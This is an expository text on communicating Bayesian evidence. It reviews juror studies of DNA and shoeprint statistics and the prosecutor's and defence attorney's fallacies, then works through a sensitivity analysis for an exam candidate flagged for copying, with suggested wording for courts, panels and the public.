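Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, allowed for such doubts in experiments with students and members of a county jury pool. The defendant's DNA matched, with a 1 in a trillion probability of a coincidental match. Judgments generally followed Bayes' rule but were too high when the risk of a laboratory error was large. People may therefore overvalue very strong DNA evidence, because such a small probability of coincidence can lead them to overlook the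 risk of laboratory error.

### Match probabilities, ratios and words

An expert can express the same strength of evidence as a match probability ("one person in a hundred would match"), as a Bayes factor ("a hundred times more likely if it came from the defendant") or in words ("moderate support"). Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested all three formats on 541 Americans recruited online. The case was a sexual assault in which the victim couldn't identify the defendant, who had a seemingly credible alibi. The evidence was DNA or a shoeprint, and its strength was either moderate (a Bayes factor of 100) or very strong (a million).

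When the forensic result was inconclusive, 3.6% of people voted to convict. When it was incriminating, 24.1% voted to convict if the evidence was DNA and 9.9% if it was a shoeprint, although the expert gave the same statistics for both. The statistics therefore didn't replace people's own views about each kind of evidence.

Match probabilities helped people most in telling strong evidence from weak. With that format, the odds of a conviction were about four times as high for very strong evidence as for moderate evidence. With the Bayes factor or the verbal scale, strength had no detectable effect on verdicts, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In their overall summary, however, Thompson and Newman say that verdicts responded to the strength of DNA evidence in every format, but to the strength of shoeprint evidence only with match probabilities. On either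 account, match probabilities worked at least as well as the other formats.

About half the participants gave their estimates on a scale that ran in tenfold steps from "impossible" to "certain". Moderate evidence, with a stated factor of 100, moved them up by 1.0 step on average, which multiplied their odds by about 10. Very strong evidence, with a stated factor of a million, moved them up by an average of 2.1 steps, which multiplied their odds by about 130.

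With the same scale, the median estimate before the incriminating result was only 1 in 1,000. The Kane County average was 36%. The cases differed, since the Kane County victim had identified the defendant, but the scale probably also contributed to the low estimates because it offered options down to 1 in 10 million. It is hard to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 on a scale from 0% to 100%.

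Words add a problem because people must guess what number the expert had in mind. The table shows a scale from the Association of Forensic Service Providers, a British body. The last column applies the scale to a suspect with a prior of 1 in 1,000.

| Phrase | Bayes factor | Probability of guilt from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or limited support | 1 to 10 | 0.1% to 1% |
| Moderate support | 10 to 100 | 1% to 9% |
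| Moderately strong support | 100 to 1,000 | 9% to 50% |
| Strong support | 1,000 to 10,000 | 50% to 91% |
| Very strong support | 10,000 to 1 million | 91% to 99.9% |
| Extremely strong support | over 1 million | over 99.9% |

A reader who hears "moderately strong support" for guilt would hardly expect guilt to still be less likely than innocence. The same phrase can also mean different things on different scales, because "strong support" begins at 1,000 here but at 10,000 on the European scale mentioned earlier.

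When evidence is weak, describing it in words can reverse its meaning. Martire and colleagues, whose work Thompson and Newman discuss, found that people sometimes treat weakly incriminating evidence as a sign of innocence. Perhaps jurors expect the prosecution to bring its best evidence, and conclude from a weak result that it has nothing better. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 should raise a probability of guilt from 10% to 36%, but a juror who hears "weak support" may lower it instead. Giving the number at least makes it clear that the evidence points towards guilt.

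People who are given numbers may still miss differences in the strength of evidence. In an experiment, *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, 2018) found that people gave less weight to the weaker probabilistic evidence but otherwise didn't distinguish between prints with different match probabilities.

None of these three formats includes a prior, so none of them can help someone who ignores it. The Bayes factor is also easy to misread. Thompson and Newman asked people whether the testimony could correctly be interpreted to mean that the DNA was a hundred (or a million) times more likely to have come from the defendant than from a random person. That interpretation treats the Bayes factor as posterior odds. Misreadings of this kind were common, and they were associated with the weight people gave the evidence and with their verdicts.

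### Counting people instead of quoting probabilities

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a well-known test of whether people use a prior. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people say there is an 80% chance that the taxi was blue, but the correct answer is 41%. They treat the Bayes factor of 4 as odds of 4 to 1 and ignore how rare blue taxis are.

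The problem is easier to solve in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases like those in the first examination table. Of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve blue taxis, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 green taxis blue. So 12 of the 29 taxis the witness calls blue would be blue. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to apply it.

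In a 2003 study of DNA evidence by Lindsey and colleagues, people who received frequencies and the expected numbers of true and false matches gave more correct posterior probabilities than people who did not. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reviews the study. The profile occurred in 1 person in a million, and the laboratory wrongly reported a match in 1 test in 100,000. If 10 million men could have left the stain, about 10 innocent men would share the profile, and the laboratory would wrongly report about 100 more as matching. Including the true source, about 111 men would match, so a man known only to have matched has less than a 1% chance of being the source.

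Counting people also protects against the prosecutor's fallacy, but it encourages the defence attorney's fallacy, which is to treat a match as worthless because other people would match too. In Thompson and Schumann's 1987 experiments, 144 students read about a robber whose hair matched the suspect's. Among those told that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, 22% gave answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy and 8% with the defence attorney's fallacy. Among those told that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, 4% gave answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy and 17% with the defence attorney's fallacy.

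Koehler and his colleagues have also shown, as Thompson and Newman note, that people give a match less weight when its description makes it easier to imagine somebody else matching. People are more likely to think of another person who matches when they read "1 out of 1,000" than when they read "0.1 out of 100", though the two are equal. An advocate can exploit this in either direction, so a writer who wants to be fair shouldn't choose the version that sounds more impressive.

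The defence attorney's fallacy was the more common one in Kaye and colleagues' study, which was unusually realistic. The researchers showed a 70-minute video of a bank robbery trial to 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty, and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. A mitochondrial DNA sequence from hairs in the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's. The prosecution's expert said the test would exclude 99.98% of Caucasians. The defence's expert answered that it could not exclude about 57 local men.

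Many jurors agreed with the defence lawyer that the match was worthless. But by the defence expert's own figures, only 10 men in 5,072 would match, so the match multiplied the odds that the hairs were the defendant's by about 500. This error, the defence attorney's fallacy, was more common than the prosecutor's fallacy, possibly because the defence lawyer argued for it explicitly while the prosecutor deliberately avoided suggesting the other.

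Natural frequencies therefore look like the best format for people who ignore the prior or read the Bayes factor as posterior odds. They are a worse choice for people who give evidence too little weight, unless the writer also says how many people the evidence has ruled out. A chart that covers the right priors might help people who underweight evidence, but the experiments haven't shown that it does so without making them overconfident.

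### A checklist for judges

Legal training doesn't prevent these mistakes. Thompson and Newman took their test of comprehension from De Keijser and Elffers, who had used it in 2012 to look for such misunderstandings among judges, lawyers and forensic scientists. Hampson (2026), in *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, gives a more recent courtroom example. In 2019 a Swedish court convicted a man of murdering his girlfriend, whom someone had found dead in a bathtub. An appeal court later overturned the verdict. The first court had not adequately considered that suicide is far more common than homicide in Sweden. (A better comparison would be limited to deaths in similar circumstances.)

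Many judges don't want to assign numerical probabilities, so Hampson proposes a checklist of 11 main questions that doesn't require them. Judges begin by stating the main hypothesis, the alternatives and the evidence. They then ask which hypothesis seems more probable before considering any of the evidence, and why. Next they ask whether the hypotheses cover every possibility, and whether each piece of evidence is more likely if the main hypothesis is true or if it is false. Finally, they ask whether some pieces of evidence depend on others, and what assumptions connect each piece to the conclusion. They may skip any question they have already dealt with.

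Asking a judge which hypothesis was more probable at the outset keeps them from overlooking the prior completely. Asking them to imagine the same evidence arising if the accused were innocent makes them less likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

But answers to the checklist are too coarse to decide a case that depends on a rare event. A judge would say that innocence is more probable at the outset whether the prior probability of guilt is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and that a flag with a Bayes factor of 2,000 is more likely if the person is guilty. Both answers are right, yet the probability of guilt after the flag is 99.6% with the first prior and 0.2% with the second. The checklist can show judges that they need a base rate, but someone still has to supply the number. Hampson also leaves out the mistake of combining independent evidence too cautiously when the product rule calls for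 multiplication, because correcting that mistake requires numbers.

Hampson says the checklist still needs empirical validation, and plans experiments to test whether people can spot errors in someone else's reasoning and avoid them in their own. The option to skip questions deserves testing too, because a judge who has overlooked the prior may believe the court has dealt with it.

The nearest evidence is an exploratory study of a more demanding method. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen each diagrammed the reasoning in the same Dutch verdict on an armed supermarket robbery, first without numbers and then with them. The diagrams without numbers revealed implicit assumptions and gaps but no probabilistic fallacies, possibly because the court had made none or because the method missed them. One researcher spent about 3 hours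 and used 23 variables in the first diagram, while the other spent 9.5 hours and used 52. Both already had experience with such models, so a busy judge would probably find the work harder.

### What mock juries leave out

Kaye and colleagues list weaknesses of the earlier DNA experiments. Several experiments used only students. Participants read brief summaries instead of watching witnesses under cross-examination, and most decided alone. Thompson and Newman's participants were more varied than students, but they earned 70 cents each and spent 20 to 30 minutes on the case.

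Experiments that stop before jurors deliberate can miss the effect of a fallacious argument. In another experiment by Thompson and Schumann, 116 people watched a four-hour video based on a real murder trial. Before deliberation, half of them voted to convict, and the arguments they had heard about a blood match made no significant difference. After deliberation, 70% voted to convict in the group where the prosecutor had argued the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence had not answered it, compared with between 17% and 30% in the other groups.

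The invented cases also differ from most accusations of rare misconduct. Someone had robbed the bank or committed the rape, so participants never had to consider whether there had been an offence, as they would if a chess player or a nurse were accused. Participants also played jurors, who hear both sides and must reach a verdict, whereas a newspaper reader may see only one number in a headline, with no judge to explain it.

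## How to write the sensitivity analysis

A newspaper reader who sees a single probability of guilt can't tell which prior produced it. The underlying article or report can state the prior, but authors often leave it out. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles, 87.9% of which did not test how the prior affected the results. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* found that 11 of 37 articles reported such a test. Twenty-seven of the 37 gave a reason for their prior but only 21 stated its values, so at least six justified a prior whose values they didn't state.

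### What the reporting guidelines require

Kruschke's guidelines are for scientists, but their rules about priors also fit an accusation well. Authors should state and justify their prior, and report the Bayes factor together with the posteriors for a range of priors. If they make a decision, they should also justify their threshold, give the break-even prior, and say whether a different prior would change the decision. Kruschke describes the request for a break-even prior as unique to these guidelines. The break-even prior shows how much a decision still depends on the prior. With a Bayes factor of 10, for example, the prior must be at least 65.5% for the posterior to reach 95%.

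Later guidance is similar. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends that authors specify and justify their priors, test their conclusions over a reasonable range of priors where feasible, and define every hypothesis fully. *A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* applies an older checklist, ROBUST, to its own results. Three of the checklist's seven items are about the prior.

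The US drug regulator's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026) goes further on where a prior comes from. It asks companies that borrow outside data for their prior to evaluate all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests scepticism, to list the sources they excluded and why, and to explain how they avoided using information selectively. An accuser wants to be right, much as a company wants its drug to succeed, so the same demands make sense for an accusation. The guidance is a non-binding draft, and *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, an article assessing it, suggests changes for the final version.

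Kruschke's guidelines rely on researchers to honestly report all their relevant data, and aren't designed to prevent selective reporting. Selection is often the biggest problem in an accusation, so the analysis also needs an account of how the accused person came to be examined.

### One flagged candidate, step by step

We knew that 10 of the 10,000 candidates in the hall had copied, but real examiners wouldn't know this. Suppose the same test flags one candidate at a small college where 50 people sat the paper, and the college imposes a penalty only if the probability of copying is at least 95%.

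The examiners first write down both hypotheses. The guilt hypothesis is that the candidate copied answers from the person in front. The innocence hypothesis is that the candidate copied nothing, and the answers match by chance or because the two revised from the same notes. These omit at least two possibilities, that the person in front might have turned round and copied from the candidate, or that both might have memorised a leaked paper. The invigilators saw nobody turn round and nobody has reported a leak, so the examiners treat the hypotheses as exhaustive and say why. They add that if evidence of a leak appears, their probabilities of guilt will only be upper limits.

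That warning belongs in the report itself. In the Dutch collision case, the expert referred the court to a general text on probability, but Mackor and Prakken found that the text didn't discuss hypotheses that don't cover every possibility.

Next, the examiners record how the candidate came to be examined. The college tested all 50 scripts with a cutoff fixed in advance, and nobody had suspected this candidate. The flag therefore counts only once, in the Bayes factor. The prior is what the examiners would have believed without it. If the college had instead run five independent tests of this kind and reported only the one that flagged the candidate, an honest candidate would have been almost five times as likely to be flagged. The Bayes factor could then fall from 2,000 to about 400. Green and colleagues also want investigators to tell the court whether their experts worked blind and, if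 not, why not.

The Bayes factor needs a low and a high value. Suppose the examiners measured the false-positive rate on pairs of candidates in different towns, who couldn't have copied from each other. The test flagged 1 in 2,500 of the pairs who had revised from the same notes and 1 in 25,000 of the other pairs. It flags 80% of copiers either way. The Bayes factor is therefore 2,000 if the two candidates at the college shared notes and 20,000 if they didn't. The 80% is also uncertain, but it matters much less, because a rate of 60% would lower the 2,000 only to 1,500.

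An examiner who thinks shared and separate notes equally likely should average the two false-positive rates, which gives about 1 in 4,500 and a Bayes factor of about 3,600. Averaging the Bayes factors instead would wrongly give 11,000. The lower Bayes factor has more influence on the correct result than the higher one, and an author with room for only one number should normally give the lower one. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios*, written for American DNA laboratories, has a similar rule. If the likelihood ratios for three population groups are 4, 1 and 0.1, a laboratory that reports only one should report 0.1, because choosing the value closest to 1 could conceal evidence in the suspect's favour.

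Both ends of the prior range need a reason. In earlier years, the examiners proved copying against 1 candidate in 10,000 per paper. Some copiers must have gone undetected, so the base rate is unlikely to be lower than that. In an anonymous survey, 1 candidate in 100 admitted copying in their most recent paper. Careless answers can inflate survey estimates of rare misconduct, so the examiners use this figure as the upper end. The 1 in 1,000 from the large hall lies between them. Nothing except the flag distinguishes this candidate from the others, so the examiners use the same range for the candidate's prior.

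An organisation that tests thousands of people should also check its range of base rates against the number of flags. If 1 in 100 of the 10,000 candidates in the hall had copied, the test would have flagged about 84 people instead of the 12 it did flag. With 50 candidates, the number of flags is too small to narrow the range much.

The examiners can now calculate the posteriors and the break-even priors.

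| Prior probability of copying | Bayes factor 2,000 (same notes) | Bayes factor 20,000 (different notes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 67% |
| Break-even prior for 95% | about 1 in 106 | about 1 in 1,054 |

The flag alone doesn't justify a penalty. If the candidates shared notes, the college would need the highest prior in its range to justify one, whereas a prior of 1 in 1,000 would be barely enough if they didn't. There is no reason to treat the six cells as equally probable, so the fact that three of them support a penalty doesn't give the college a 50% chance of being right to punish.

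The last step is to say what would change the conclusion. Looking at both candidates' notes might show which column applies. The examiners could also compare the scripts by hand for signs that shared notes wouldn't explain, such as identical crossings-out. As before, suppose they would find such signs for 80% of copiers and 5% of honest candidates. Finding them would raise the 67% in the table to 97%, but the 17% only to 76%. Finding none would lower the 95% in the top row to 81%. Raising every cell to at least 95% would take new evidence with a Bayes factor of about 95.

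### Drawing the graph

Kruschke recommends plotting the posterior against the prior, with a horizontal line at the threshold and a label where the curve crosses it. For rare misconduct, the prior axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear axis from 0 to 1 the college's whole range would fit into the first hundredth of the width.

For this case, the horizontal axis could run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with equal spacing for each tenfold step. The vertical axis shows the probability of copying from 0% to 100%. The two curves rise with almost the same shape, and the one for a Bayes factor of 20,000 lies about one tenfold step to the left of the other. They cross the 95% line at priors of 1 in 1,054 and 1 in 106, and a vertical line drops from each crossing to a label on the horizontal axis. Shading covers the priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, with a note at each end giving the source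 of that figure.

Readers find their own prior on the axis and look up at the curves. Both curves are below the threshold in roughly the left half of the shaded band. Only the curve for 20,000 is above it in almost all of the right half, and both are above it in a thin strip at the right-hand edge. The widths of these regions depend on the logarithmic axis, so a caption should warn readers not to treat them as probabilities.

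Near the top of the graph, a posterior of 99% looks almost the same as one of 99.9%, although innocence is ten times as probable in the first case. A second scale on the right can show how many of every 1,000 people accused on such evidence would be innocent. Two curves are easy to read, but Kruschke warns that several would be cluttered and prefers a table for comparing many Bayes factors.

### Four ways to report the same result

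| Format | Result for this candidate | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor alone | 2,000 to 20,000 | How strongly the flag points to copying | How probable copying is |
| One posterior with its prior | 67% if 1 candidate in 1,000 copies and the two shared notes | A probability and the assumptions behind it | How much other assumptions would change it |
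| Table or curve | 17% to 99.5% | The result for their own prior | Which prior is right |
| Break-even prior | 1 in 106 or 1 in 1,054 | What they must believe in order to act | How far the probability is from the threshold |

Reporting a Bayes factor alone is the riskiest choice for people without training, who often mistake it for the odds of guilt. But it leaves the prior entirely to the reader, which is why courts tend to prefer it.

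A single posterior reported with its prior is the easiest result to quote and to misquote. A journalist who shortens "67% if 1 candidate in 1,000 copies" will probably keep only the 67%.

A table or curve doesn't favour any one reader's prior if it covers a wide enough range. But people may take the middle row as the author's answer, even if it is there only to show the trend. An author who thinks one row is more plausible than the others should say so and explain why.

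A break-even prior reduces the dispute to whether copying was more or less probable than 1 in 106 before the test. But it doesn't show how far a prior is from the break-even point. With a Bayes factor of 2,000, priors of 1 in 110 and 1 in 100,000 are both below it, but they give posteriors of 94.8% and 2%. The break-even prior also depends on the threshold, and would be about 1 in 21 if the college required a posterior of 99%.

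For most accusations, it is best to put a break-even prior in the summary and a two-way table below it. The break-even prior shows a busy reader what the decision depends on, and the table shows how much being wrong about the prior would matter.

### Wording for a court

Some courts let an expert report the strength of the evidence but not the probability of guilt. Forensic laboratories have a form of words for this. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), examiners usually say that the findings are, for instance, "much more probable" under one hypothesis than under another. The form is right because it describes the findings and not the defendant, but the phrase is vague without a number. An expert in the college case could write:

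> The test flagged this candidate's script as unusually similar to the script of the person in front. I considered two explanations, first that the candidate copied from that person and second that the candidate copied nothing. A flag is about 2,000 times more probable under the first explanation than under the second if the two had revised from the same notes, and about 20,000 times more probable if they had not. I do not know whether they had. These figures are not the odds that the candidate copied. Those odds also depend on how likely copying was before the test, which is a question for the court. I have assumed that nobody leaked the paper and that the person in front did not copy from the candidate. If either assumption is wrong, my figures may not apply.

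If the court admits base rates, the expert can add that the examiners proved copying against 1 candidate in 10,000 per paper, and that 1 in 100 said in an anonymous survey that they had copied. If the court also admits a chart, the two-way table can go in an appendix.

Green and colleagues list duties that affect the rest of the report. Experts must not leave out facts that could weaken their opinion, and must call it provisional if they have too little data. They must also give the other side their calculations and any software they used. An expert who has only a p-value can still warn the court that a low p-value doesn't make coincidence improbable.

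### Wording for a disciplinary panel

A panel has to decide what to do, so its report can start with a recommendation:

> The flag alone does not justify a penalty, because the panel must be at least 95% sure that the candidate copied. If the two candidates revised from the same notes, the panel can be that sure only if it put the chance of copying at 1 in 106 or higher before seeing the test result. If they used different notes, 1 in 1,054 is enough. Past cases and an anonymous survey suggest a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The probability that the candidate copied therefore ranges from 17% (same notes, 1 in 10,000) to 99.5% (different notes, 1 in 100). We recommend finding out which notes the candidates used and having an examiner compare the two scripts by hand, along with several other pairs, without knowing which pair the test flagged.

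The table should come next, with the reasons for both ends of the range. Panel members may have reasons for a different prior. The chair should ask them to state that prior before they discuss the flag, so that the flag doesn't influence it.

### Wording for the public

The college shouldn't name the candidate at this stage. If the story is already public, a statement can use counts of people instead of probabilities:

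> A computer check found that one candidate's answers were unusually similar to a neighbour's. This does not prove that the candidate copied. Suppose 100,000 people take this paper. The check will flag about 800 people who copied if 1 in 100 people copy, but only about 8 if 1 in 10,000 do. In either case, it will also flag up to 40 people who did not copy. We do not know how common copying is, and we are still investigating.

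The phrase "up to 40" covers the uncertainty about how many people shared notes, since the check would flag about 40 honest people if everyone had revised from the same notes as their neighbour and about 4 if nobody had. A headline can say "Exam check can't yet show whether candidate copied". This is less exciting than a percentage, but it is accurate even if someone reads only the headline.

### Common faults and their corrections

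The most common fault is reporting a single probability, such as "There is a 95% probability that the candidate copied." The figure comes from the top row of the table, but readers can't tell that from the sentence. A corrected version is "Assuming the two shared notes, the probability that the candidate copied is 95% if 1 candidate in 100 copies, but 17% if 1 in 10,000 does."

It is harder to detect a range that the examiner chose after seeing the result. Suppose an examiner sees the 17%, decides that a prior of 1 in 10,000 is unrealistic, and reports that the probability lies between 67% and 99.5%. The examiner may have a good reason for dropping the lowest prior, but readers can't tell whether it was dropped for that reason or to strengthen the case. The examiner should record the range, with a date, before running the test, and should report the original alongside any later revision.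 As a further precaution, the FDA's draft suggests that drug companies decide how they will borrow from past trials before they know the results. The equivalent for the college is to decide which surveys to use before reading their figures.

Someone who takes over a case after the test can't do any of this, but they can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the result to set the range. They can also rely on the break-even prior, which doesn't depend on the range.

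Some authors vary the prior, but not far enough to include the one their critics hold. If the college tried only priors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, a Bayes factor of 2,000 would give posteriors from 95% to 98%. The result would look robust, but the candidate's lawyer, who thinks that 1 in 10,000 is realistic, would learn nothing from it. The paper on Nakamura's streak made a related mistake by leaving its own headline prior out of its graph. Kruschke advises choosing alternatives that answer "a reasonable sceptic". The easiest way to find out what a sceptic believes is to ask, so the college should invite the candidate's side to propose a prior, with reasons, and add it to the table. Bozza and colleagues point out that when a court states its range openly, the parties can argue about whether it is reasonable and an appeal court can review the reasoning.

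The remaining mistake is to vary the prior but keep the Bayes factor fixed. If the examiners had used only a Bayes factor of 20,000, their posteriors would have run from 67% to 99.5%, and copying would have seemed more likely than not in every row. The column for 2,000 shows that the candidate may well be honest. Kruschke therefore asks authors who vary the assumptions inside a Bayes factor to report the new break-even prior each time.

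A second column doesn't protect against an error that affects both columns. Suppose a scanning fault gives 1 honest candidate in 10,000 a copy of a neighbour's answers, which the test then flags. The Bayes factor of 2,000 falls to about 1,600. The Bayes factor of 20,000 falls much further, to about 5,700, because in that case the fault causes more false flags than the test does. The examiners should therefore check the original paper scripts before they rely on the right-hand column.
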